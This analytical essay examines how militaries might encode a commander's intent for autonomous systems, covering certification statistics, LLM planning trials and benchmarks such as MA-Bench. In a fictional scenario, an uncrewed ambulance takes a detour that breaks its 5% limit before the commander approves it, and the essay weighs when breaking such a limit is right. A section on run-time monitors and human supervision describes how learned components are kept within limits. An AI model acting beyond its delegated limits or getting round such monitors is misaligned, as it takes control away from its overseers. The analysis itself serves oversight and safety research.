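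Witnesses raised this problem in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who approves a strike often lacks the time or information to challenge a recommendation. If she is right, software may in effect make decisions that an army formally reserves for people. Directive 3000.09 may not apply in such cases, because it covers weapons and a program that recommends targets may not count as one, though CSIS argues that it should.

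Lacey draws the opposite lesson about human control and predicts that any force that keeps people "in the loop", or even "on the loop" as supervisors, will lose once AI can match humans at every cognitive task. That may be true of engagements that last seconds, where navies already let software fire. But the argument is about speed, and if a machine's representation of its commander's purpose is wrong, acting faster only makes its mistakes happen sooner.

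### An order with a 5% limit

Hepworth and colleagues propose judging these systems by "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts on its own within the bounds of the commander's intent. The usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Such oversight needs a working radio link and time to think, and an enemy will try to remove both. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who modelled the idea on advance care directives, in which patients record how doctors should treat them if they can no longer answer.

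In their fictional example, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander decides to send the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes: one fast but exposed, one partly covered, and one slow but well hidden. The commander chooses the partly covered route and gives the vehicle a spoken order to put concealment before speed and to report if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle confirms the order in a back-brief.

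On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and reports this to the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this too, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message finally arrives.

A percentage is a good way to set limits on delegation, because a commander can say it in a few seconds and software can test it. If the journey should take an hour, the vehicle may lose three minutes without calling back, and the detour would add a little over four. But the order does not specify whether delays add up, so a vehicle that judged each one separately could take three detours of 4% each and arrive 12% late without calling. The order also requires the vehicle to notify the commander but not to wait for an answer, and it does not cover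 a lost link. One more sentence could fix each of these gaps, but this order was written for a scenario, without a wounded soldier nearby, and commanders in the field will leave out at least as much.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a success for mission command, and in their story it is, because the casualty is stable and the detour is the fastest route that keeps the vehicle hidden. But if the commander had set the 5% limit because friendly artillery was due to shell the area soon afterwards, exceeding it would be a disaster, even though the order and everything the vehicle could sense would be the same. Whether a subordinate should break a limit depends on why the commander set it, and the order does not include the reason.

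The vehicle would also have difficulty if its priorities conflicted. The order puts concealment before speed, but the purpose is to save a life. If the casualty started bleeding again and the fastest route would draw fire onto the rest of the unit, the right choice would depend on how much danger to the others this commander would accept. A human medic might not know that either, but would probably have some idea.

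US policy would not have prevented any of this, since Directive 3000.09 does not cover an unarmed ambulance. But the example takes for granted things that real developers lacked: its software understands spoken orders, plans well in difficult terrain, and has already been certified for the mission.

### Unwillingness or reasonable caution

Reluctance to delegate to machines was probably not an independent cause of most of the gap between research and fielded systems. The early projects required little delegation, and the main American policy came too late to stop them. The Navy and the Army let software fire weapons when they had a pressing reason to. No developer seems to have demonstrated a system built around commander's intent that performed as well as a human subordinate, so the public record contains no case of an armed force rejecting one.

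Commanders who did hold back usually had good reason. The Air Force restricted Patriot after friendly aircrew had died, and an officer who kept delegating to a lieutenant with that record would be negligent. Such distrust results largely from the systems' brittleness and poor evidence about their reliability, so listing it as a separate obstacle would count the same problem twice. It should also fade as systems prove reliable, though perhaps slowly, since officers remember accidents better than uneventful days.

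This conclusion is weaker for armed robots that would choose targets to serve a commander's purpose. Policy does limit these weapons, and many people would object to them even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Reluctance may also have affected projects before they reached an approving authority. Deep Green's designers restricted what it would do because they expected commanders to dislike machine-generated plans. If officers left such systems out of their requirements for the same reason, there would be no record of a refusal.

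## Certification: what an approving authority must be shown

However much officers trusted a cockpit assistant, it could not enter service until an authority had found the aircraft safe with that software on board. The Department of the Air Force's policy on airworthiness, *DAFPD 62-6* (2025), defines it as an aircraft's ability to "safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. This definition does not cover tactics, so an aircraft could be airworthy even if its software suggested a foolish attack. But an assistant that hides a fuel warning or moves the controls immediately affects flight safety.

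### From a requirement to an airworthiness finding

Most developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, an industry document from 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts it as a way to satisfy the rules on software, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises it in the United States.

Engineers assign software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from A (a failure could destroy the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). The closer the level is to A, the more evidence they need. Level E software needs no testing, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

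The developers then write requirements and break them down until a programmer can turn each one directly into code. An invented missile warning might go through these stages:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew of an approaching missile |
| High-level software requirement | Show the warning within half a second of detection |
| Low-level software requirement | If two successive sensor readings are positive, draw the missile symbol |
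| Code | A few lines that do this |
| Test | Two positive readings produce the symbol in time, and one does not |

An evaluator must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every line of code back to a requirement.

Next, the developers run the tests and record structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Level A software needs a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives evaluators a five-step method for checking it by hand.

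The invented Aegis rule joins five conditions with "and", which gives 32 combinations of true and false. Six tests are enough for this kind of coverage: one in which all five conditions hold, and five in which a different condition fails each time while the other four hold. A similar rule with twenty conditions would need 21 tests instead of more than a million.

Software is one part of the airworthiness assessment for American military aircraft, which is based on the handbook MIL-HDBK-516. The programme office and the airworthiness authority agree on which criteria apply and how to show compliance with each. The office then gathers the evidence and reports on it, and the authority decides whether to approve the aircraft. The latest edition, 516D, came out on 29 May 2026. According to Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), the new edition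 separates the checks an aircraft needs before flight testing from those it needs before operations, and existing contracts will stay with the previous edition, 516C.

Under U.S. Air Force rules, an aircraft that misses a certification criterion may still fly if the programme resolves the hazard or a designated official accepts the remaining risk. Certification therefore depends partly on demand for the aircraft, since an official is more likely to accept a risk when the benefit is large.

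### Where a commander's purpose fits badly

Nobody could fill in the table above for the requirement "Do what the commander would want". A test needs an expected result, and in a situation the commander has not considered, there isn't one until somebody asks the commander. Developers can substitute testable requirements, such as "keep the vehicle out of sight", but the evidence then shows only that the software meets those requirements. Somebody still has to argue that meeting them achieves the commander's purpose. Britain's airworthiness regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, recognises this difficulty in general terms. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) advises developers to take particular care when showing how their evidence establishes that a system meets the intent of users' high-level requirements.

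Rules that are individually correct can also interfere with each other. When the Pilot's Associate zoomed in on an enemy missile and hid the pilot's own missile, it was probably following its requirement for defensive displays. Tests of the attack rules and the defence rules could each have achieved full structural coverage without running the two sets of rules together. The software's 500-odd information requirements make at least 124,750 pairs. An expert who spent one minute checking each pair would need about fourteen months of full-time work, and some conflicts involve three or more requirements.

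Structural coverage also measures only code that exists. If a firing rule has no condition for the tanker the ship is escorting, no measurement of the rule's code will reveal the omission. Most of the gaps Rouse and Hammer found were of this kind.

The authority must also decide what exactly it is approving, because intent changes with every order. If each encoded order counted as new software, a brigade would need a new approval every few days. DO-178C offers a partial solution, since it lets developers verify some data files separately from the program that reads them. The authority could approve the program once and treat each order as data, but it would need evidence that the program behaves safely with any order the notation allows, including badly written ones. A more restrictive notation is easier to approve, which is a practical reason to prefer a few fields or a small set of plays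 to an expressive grammar.

### 300,000 hours without a failure

Developers would find it hard to replace this argument about requirements with flight testing alone, because showing a low failure rate takes many hours without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

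| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 20 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 6 months |
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 50 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000,000 hours | 3,000,000,000 | 500,000 years |

The last row is the usual civil standard for failures that would destroy an airliner. A single failure during the trial raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so demonstrating the rate in the middle row would then take about 474,000 hours.

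The helicopter associate's 91 sorties fall far short of any of these figures. If each lasted an hour and a half and the software never made a dangerous mistake, the flights would show only that such mistakes happened less often than about once every 45 hours.

No test programme can demonstrate the failure rate in the table's bottom row, so authorities rely on evidence about how developers built the software. That evidence doesn't establish a failure rate either, but it does show that the developers looked for mistakes carefully. The long safety record of airliners suggests that this approach works well for functions whose requirements engineers can write down.

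Testers of intent software could save much time by skipping uneventful hours. If a surprise that upsets the plan comes once in 100 hours, software that mishandles one surprise in 1,000 will fail once in 100,000 hours. To demonstrate that failure rate, it would have to handle about 3,000 staged surprises without an error. If a commander took ten minutes to judge each response, the trial would take about 500 hours of commanders' time, which an army could provide.

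But the result would hold only if the staged surprises resembled those of a real war, and an enemy will look for ones that weren't tested. A perfect score is also an odd requirement, since the battalion commanders in Shattuck's study accepted only 53% of their own officers' answers. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that when software replaces human decisions, it may be appropriate to show that it performs at least as well as an existing target. If that target were 53%, a program would need about 62 acceptable answers out of 100 to show that it was no worse. This may be the most achievable test for intent software, but armies tolerate that rate in captains partly because supervisors limit the damage, so an authority might well reject it as a target.

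### Programmes that never asked for approval

There is no record of anyone applying to certify either cockpit associate. If nobody did, certification cannot have directly stopped either programme. Somebody must have cleared the helicopter prototype for test flights, but that is not approval for the fleet. MIL-HDBK-516 first appeared in 2002, after both programmes had ended, although the services had other ways of approving aircraft before then.

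The prospect of certification could still have put buyers off. Suppose, using invented figures, that an associate would be worth $300 million to the Army and that finishing and certifying it would cost $100 million, whether or not it was approved. With a 90% chance of approval, the Army could expect to gain $170 million. With a 30% chance, it could expect to lose $10 million, and a sensible official would let the project lapse even though no authority had refused approval. In 1991 Gliatti remarked that better verification would help developers sell their systems, which suggests that people in the field saw the problem in much the same way.

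If certification had been the main concern, however, somebody would probably have tried a smaller version. Software that only adds symbols to a map, while the crew keeps its other instruments, should have a lower assurance level and need less evidence than software that releases flares. Yet neither service fielded a display-only associate, at least under either programme's name, although the helicopter crews had liked their display aids. This suggests, though not conclusively, that certification was not the whole explanation. Misleading displays have caused accidents, so an authority might have assigned even a simple one a fairly high level. Deep Green and the machine-readable orders language also stalled, though neither needed an airworthiness finding.

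### What learned models do to the evidence

An evaluator can ask which requirement a line of a hand-written program serves, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set in training, none of which serves a requirement on its own. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats systems that learn their abilities as a new challenge for this reason. The Military Aviation Authority says the main difference from ordinary software is in the low-level requirements and their verification, the rows of the table closest to the code.

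Structural coverage loses most of its value too. The code that runs a network mostly repeats multiplications and additions, so a few inputs may exercise every line. A developer could report full coverage without learning anything about where the network goes wrong.

The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises programme offices that such designs typically do not meet all of the handbook's expectations for software, so the offices may need special architectures and criteria written for the individual aircraft. One reason it gives is that these functions can be non-deterministic, meaning the same input may produce different outputs. That is true of systems that keep learning or choose among outputs at random. A network with fixed weights can be made to give the same output for the same input every time, but its response to an untried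 input is still hard to predict.

On the same day, the Air Force issued a companion notice, *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* (2022), about ordinary computer chips with several processing cores. The cores compete for memory, which can delay a critical calculation unpredictably. Air Force engineers began studying the problem in 2016, and by 2022 they could attach a long table of draft standards and methods for meeting them. The notice on AI has no such table and recommends that programme offices consult the experts early.

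When developers change conventional software, they can trace which requirements the change affects and repeat those tests. Retraining a neural network may change every number in it, so earlier test results no longer describe the system that is flying. If fifty aircraft each fly 300 hours a year and the developer retrains the model every six months, each version accumulates 7,500 hours. Even with no failures, that supports an upper bound of only one failure in 2,500 hours, and the count restarts with the next version. Some evidence from an older version is surely still relevant, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much.

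The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined range of conditions. It expects systems that adapt in use to be a significant certification challenge. A fixed language model can still follow a new commander's orders, because they are inputs and require no retraining. Defining the range of conditions is harder, since the input could be any paragraph an officer might write. The model doesn't need a formal grammar to understand an order, but one might still be useful because it would limit the inputs the developer has to test.

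### Standards in preparation

A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working since 2019 on a civil aviation standard for learned systems, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. By August 2025 the committee had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for the standard itself. The committee also opened the draft for comment from August 2025 until mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public notice that the final version is out.

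*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about a chip for running neural networks, describes the draft process as W-shaped. In the first V, developers design and validate the model. In the second, they implement it on the flight hardware and verify it again, because converting a model for a smaller computer can change its outputs. The standard relies on DO-178C for the surrounding software, and the industry expects EASA to accept the standard as a means of complying with its future rules.

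Reinforcement learning may have to wait longer. EUROCAE planned a separate analysis of the gaps in the standard's treatment of it for June 2027.

EASA's guidance so far, a concept paper in its second issue, covers software that assists people or works in a team with them, but not software that acts without them. It would therefore cover a cockpit associate but not a robot that pursues a commander's purpose alone. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 EASA was moving from general guidance towards requirements for particular domains.

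Researchers have started with narrow tasks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, cites a design for a runway sign classifier at Level C, the middle of the scale. Any pilot can confirm the correct reading of a runway sign, so developers can label thousands of pictures and count the errors. The new standard should help with tasks like this, but it will help less with intent, where only the commander knows the correct label.

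British defence rules leave room for negotiation. For certified aircraft, an applicant proposes a way of assuring the AI and seeks the Military Aviation Authority's agreement. The applicant can draw on EASA's guidance, the unfinished industry standard, or a University of York method for building a safety argument around machine learning. For drones outside full certification, scrutiny depends partly on the risk to other people's lives, so software that follows intent may be easier to bring into service on a small drone over empty ground than in a crewed helicopter. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, guidance to industry on the defence ministry's wider AI rules also calls for evidence about the whole system as well as the model, and for continuing review after the first approval.

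### A simple monitor around a complicated component

If nobody can verify the learned component, developers can verify something simpler that limits what it does. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The learned component proposes an action, and a small conventional program, the monitor, checks whether the action would keep the aircraft within fixed limits. If it would, the action goes ahead. If not, the monitor hands control to a simple backup, which might level the wings and climb, or fly home. For an uncrewed aircraft, the check could look like this:

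```
IF    the aircraft can still turn before the boundary
AND   its predicted height stays above the minimum
AND   it has enough fuel to return
THEN  carry out the proposed command
ELSE  switch to the backup controller
```

Developers can trace and test these few lines using ordinary DO-178C methods. The F-16 already has a similar system for its human pilots, which automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The Military Aviation Authority recommends monitors built with traditional techniques to make the AI less safety-critical, and mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches for drones.

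A monitor can greatly reduce the evidence needed. Suppose the learned component proposes a dangerous action less than once in 100 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these. Dangerous actions then get through less than once in 100,000 hours. By the same 3/*n* rule, 300 failure-free hours would support the first figure and 3,000 successful tests the second, though the combined confidence is somewhat lower than 95%. Showing the same overall rate for the component alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours. The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the component's, which may not be true if both rely on the same faulty height sensor.

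A monitor also has to act early. If it needs two seconds to react, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary at 200 metres per second covers 400 metres in that time, and a 3g sideways turn then takes it another 1,360 metres forward, so the monitor must step in almost 1.8 kilometres before the boundary. If it kept this margin on every side of a ten-kilometre square, the learned component could use only about 42% of the area. A monitor that took the aircraft's heading into account would waste less space but be more complicated and so harder to verify.

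The backup must also be safe. A supply robot can usually stop, and a reconnaissance drone can return home. But a missile-defence system that stops firing leaves its ship exposed, and a drone that returns home may leave the platoon it was protecting without cover. Flight safety may then require the drone to return while the commander's purpose requires it to stay.

People can do the monitor's job during tests. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that in July 2026 DARPA and the Air Force were flying F-16s modified for AI control with a human "on the loop". Permission to test under supervision is a step forward, but a system must still pass later checks before it can be used in operations, and an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its radio link has no one to supervise it.

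Under run-time assurance, formal representations of intent would do less than their inventors planned. A learned model could interpret the purpose while a monitor enforces the limits, such as an area, a deadline or a place to avoid. For the ambulance robot, a monitor could check whether a detour adds more than 5% to the journey, but not whether the commander would object. Engineers can write standing limits, such as a minimum height, once and apply them to every mission. Limits particular to an operation have to come from its commander, and the officers in Klein's study mentioned outcomes to avoid least often. If a commander needs a bridge intact but leaves that out of the order, the monitor won't stop the software from destroying it.

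## Trials of language models on commanders' intent

Software can use limits and purposes only after someone has entered them, and for most of this history a programmer had to do that by hand. In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool could extract them from a commander's own prose.

### From a paragraph of intent to a score

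The tool first analyses the language and grammar of a freely written intent to find the relevant information. It then shows the commander what it found, partly as a picture, to serve as a back-brief. Finally, it derives a measure of effectiveness, a formula that a simulator can use to score plans.

The formula matters most because a planning program may try thousands of courses of action in a simulated battle and recommend the one with the best score. Suppose a platoon commander writes "seize the bridge quickly and with few casualties". Plan A takes one hour and results in four casualties, and plan B takes three hours and results in one. If the formula counts each casualty as 30 minutes of delay, plan A scores 180 minutes and plan B 210, so the program recommends A because lower is better. If each casualty counts as 60 minutes, the scores are 300 and 240, and the program recommends B. Both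 formulas fit the commander's sentence, so a back-brief that repeats "quickly, with few casualties" would not reveal which one the software was using, but showing the commander the two plans and asking which is better would.

Schadd and colleagues tried the tool with platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade, who were pleasantly surprised by how much it understood and liked being able to check it. Their response suggests that encoding intent need not take much effort, since the commander only has to write a paragraph. But this part of the test was qualitative, and users can be wrong about what helps them, as the drone operators were when they gave near-perfect ratings to camera tools that lowered their scores. In a stricter test, each commander would rank six plans, and researchers would compare that ranking with the formula's. The fifteen pairs in such a ranking are enough to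 expose a badly wrong formula in one sitting.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run larger trials under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, companies and Air Force programmers build planning tools in about two weeks, and the organisers compare the tools' results with those of military staff working without them. The Air Force said the tools in the first trial, in the summer of 2025, made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

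The second experiment tested software on a narrow task, choosing the best available weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". It adds that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he gives the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

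These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the official one compares the software with people, who also produce bad plans, while Claude was asking whether the plans would work. He gave no percentage, so the 70% for one tool is the only public figure for that experiment.

The third experiment, in September 2025, covered whole courses of action, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports much better results for the software.

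| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan across air, sea, space and cyberspace |
| Staff without the tools | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under one minute |
| Measure of quality | "Accuracy" or "validity" | Share of plans "viable and tactically valid" |
| Staff's result | No figure, but similar to the software's | 48% |
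| Software's result | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the staff generally. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores makes it look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each wrote thirty plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of being valid, the top score would average about 93%. But luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, offered better explanations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of reading, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets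 of missile data, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

The winning company had also prepared those pages for its software. According to Ohlund, its developers had standardized the data, reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written passages, which presumably included the commander's intent. If so, people had done at least some of the encoding for the tool that achieved the best result in the series.

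The measure of quality is also limited because it does not show how often plans aligned with the commander's intent, as the official account says they are supposed to. A plan to protect the drifting ship could be viable and tactically valid if it destroyed the attackers, even if the commander mainly wanted to keep the ship's equipment out of enemy hands.

The published accounts also leave unclear how much of the planning was done by language models. Ohlund's remarks suggest that some tools used them, but in the second experiment two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. That speed looks more typical of a conventional search program than of a language model writing out each plan.

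Such output is useful only if somebody can check it. At two minutes a plan, an officer would need 20 minutes to check ten plans, longer than the staff took to write three. An officer who needs only one workable plan can stop at the first that passes, which takes about three minutes on average if 70% of plans are valid. The danger then is that the officer misses a subtle error. An officer who catches only half of the invalid plans would accept an invalid one about 18% of the time. If 97% of the tool's plans were valid, that would fall to 1.5%.

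Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The series continued in 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a scenario in which the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, but gives no figures for how many plans were viable. Ohlund wants to give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where a statement of intent should matter most.

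### Plans written by language models

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced COA-GPT in 2024. The system gives a language model military doctrine and the mission, as text or images, and returns courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). It was still an experimental platform when soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin in July 2026. Amar Marathe, its programme manager, says in the laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) that communicating intent clearly to machines across a team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. To address this, the laboratory lets leaders sketch on a shared map, much as Deep Green's designers proposed in 2008.

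*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides planning among several language-model agents. One looks for routes, another assesses the situation, and a third coordinates the units. Rules then check the plan against hard limits such as ammunition and weapon range, and the agents try again if the plan fails. In simulation, the full system improved mission success by 19.4% over a model that wrote the whole plan in one step, and cut the cost of operations by 41.7%.

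The comparison supports checking a model's plans, but one-step plans are a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues say that such plans can seem coherent but be physically impossible. They also built a tougher opponent, which predicts where important units will go and moves to stop them. It suppressed the attackers 31.8% more than the older rule-based opponent did, so plans that succeeded against the older one might fail against the new one. Neither measure shows whether a successful plan achieved its goal in a way the commander would have accepted.

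*Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2025) describes another system that relies on rules. It uses an overhead view of a simulated arena to give each ground robot a task, such as attacking, supporting a partner or luring an enemy. The system won more than 80% of its matches against other methods. But its training examples came from a table of rules, including one that tells the last surviving robot to retreat if it faces several enemies. The model can blend these rules more smoothly than the table can, but people still had to write them by hand. Every match also had the same purpose, eliminating the other team, so the system never had to adapt to a new commander.

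A rule table takes little work to write for a small arena but much more for a campaign. In 2023 a contractor on a DARPA planning project was still having experts draw possible events as flowcharts, and a retired Air Force master sergeant drafted a flowchart with almost a thousand events (Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame 'strategic chaos' with AI*).

### Translating orders into logic

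Developers can have a language model write the formal representation and leave the planning to conventional software. Much of the research on this approach uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) traces the field from hand-built grammars that accept only restricted English to large language models, which are now the most common method and beat earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

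*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) combines the two. At each step, the model may choose only from the symbols the grammar allows next, so it cannot write an ill-formed formula. This raised accuracy by about 5% on average over earlier methods, and by about 14% on kinds of instruction the model had not been trained on. Hieb and Schade's grammar for orders could therefore still be useful for limiting what a model may write, and officers would not have to learn it.

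But *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) argues that high scores in this field are misleading. The best systems were already nearly perfect on the existing benchmarks, but those benchmarks tested a formula's logical structure and not its grounding (whether its symbols refer to the right things in a new environment). For example, if there are two bridges, a system can translate the structure of "always hold the bridge" correctly but link "the bridge" to the wrong one.

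Even correct grounding leaves room for error. An order to hold a bridge until the reserve has crossed has at least two translations:

```
Strong:  hold(bridge) UNTIL crossed(reserve)
         and the reserve must cross at some point

Weak:    hold(bridge) UNTIL crossed(reserve)
         or hold it forever if the reserve never crosses
```

Both are legal formulas, and they agree as long as the plan works. If the enemy destroys the reserve on its way to the bridge, the strong version can't be satisfied, and a planner will report that no plan exists. Under the weak version, the unit holds the bridge indefinitely for a reserve that isn't coming. The commander probably wants neither, and the sentence gives no alternative. A model given the purpose of the crossing could suggest one, but it would get no credit on a benchmark that marks one formula as correct.

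Running the translator on a robot is a separate problem. According to the 2026 paper, no earlier study was known to have compared accuracy and running time on the same hardware. A vehicle that has lost contact with headquarters but can still hear a soldier beside it would have to interpret new orders on its own computer, so it may not match the best accuracy achieved in a data centre.

### Rewording, unfamiliar crises and missing facts

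Two officers may express the same intent in different words, and a dependable subordinate should respond to both the same way. If a model interpreted each wording correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would interpret all ten of ten wordings correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

A commander who gives one order to one machine would still face only a 2% chance of a mistake. The 82% figure matters more to an army that gives the same order to ten machines, each in slightly different words. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. None of the public results from DASH or the course-of-action studies shows the effect of changing only the wording of the commander's intent.

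Models can also have strengths and weaknesses that nobody would predict from experience with people. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes tests by the evaluator METR in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who saw only the robotics result might reasonably trust the model with the easy task without checking its work.

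*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how language models handle unfamiliar and incomplete military material. Experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve planning documents for each, none of which were on the public internet. The documents included unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The model had to produce a mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the analyses, and another model marked them.

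The best of twenty models met 62% of the requirements. Results for the main group of sixteen varied a good deal with the kind of reasoning and the part of the analysis:

| What the analysis had to do | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| State something found in one document | 58% |
| Combine facts from several documents | 49% |
| Infer a judgement that no document states | 33% |
| Identify constraints and restraints | 72% |
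| Explain the higher mission and intent | 66% |
| Identify future decision points | 38% |
| List what the commander must learn before deciding | 31% |

The models were fairly good at restating a higher headquarters' intent but poor at working out what it implied for later decisions. In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change, which they may carry out only if the national leadership orders it. One requirement was to recognise the tension between these two tasks and keep them separate, in practice and in how others see them. In another part of the scenario, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another, but never connected these points to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

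At least 60% of the failures were omissions. Models also made about four of the listed mistakes per brief. They did so especially often when stating known facts, where they erred on 44% of the opportunities, for example by treating an unconfirmed report as true. More reasoning time did not reliably help. The content filter of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, also cut off nine briefs mid-sentence without a refusal message. Human staff would notice that a brief was incomplete, but a vehicle waiting for instructions might fail to detect it.

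The scores don't show that the models are worse than officers. A planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written ones to compare with the models'. Human teams would surely miss some of the requirements too. The 3,000-word limit also kept some of the models' findings out of the briefs, since GPT-6 Astra's weighted score rose by 0.078 when the limit was removed (a perfect brief scores 1). Four trained planners who marked the same 190 items split evenly on 26 of them, so some of the failures are debatable.

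MA-Bench's results are evidence against the idea that training on large amounts of text gives models everything a staff officer uses to interpret an order. But its low scores on unfamiliar crises don't prove that models are brittle, because showing a drop in performance would require a matching set of familiar crises, which the benchmark lacks.

Teams of people and software may do better than the software alone. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that planning teams using AI agents from the Pentagon's Thunderforge programme completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and that their work was as good or better. It summarises a Breaking Defense item promoting an e-book by Scale AI, which supplies the Thunderforge software and employs most of the people behind MA-Bench. The test was reportedly independent, but the figure was publicised through the vendor's marketing, so it deserves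 less weight than MA-Bench, whose data anyone can check.

### Drafting for a person and tasking a machine

By 2026 the military was already using language models widely, mostly for drafting. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that it had cleared for controlled unclassified information, and later added Grok and ChatGPT (Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Within six months more than 1.6 million people had used it and created hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Pentagon's AI office. In a typical case reported by DefenseScoop (2026), a short-staffed team had to write a report for Congress, and an official told it to use GenAI.mil and do its best.

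GenAI.mil is more widely used in everyday work than any formal representation of intent has been, and it doesn't contain one. A user can paste in a commander's intent paragraph and ask for a draft annex to the order. If the draft gets the purpose wrong, someone who knows the commander can correct it before anyone acts on it.

When software tasks a machine, its output becomes the command. If the software mistranslates an "until", the error goes straight to the vehicle unless the designers have arranged for an officer to catch it. Accuracy that is good enough for drafting may therefore be far too low for tasking, even when both start from the same paragraph.

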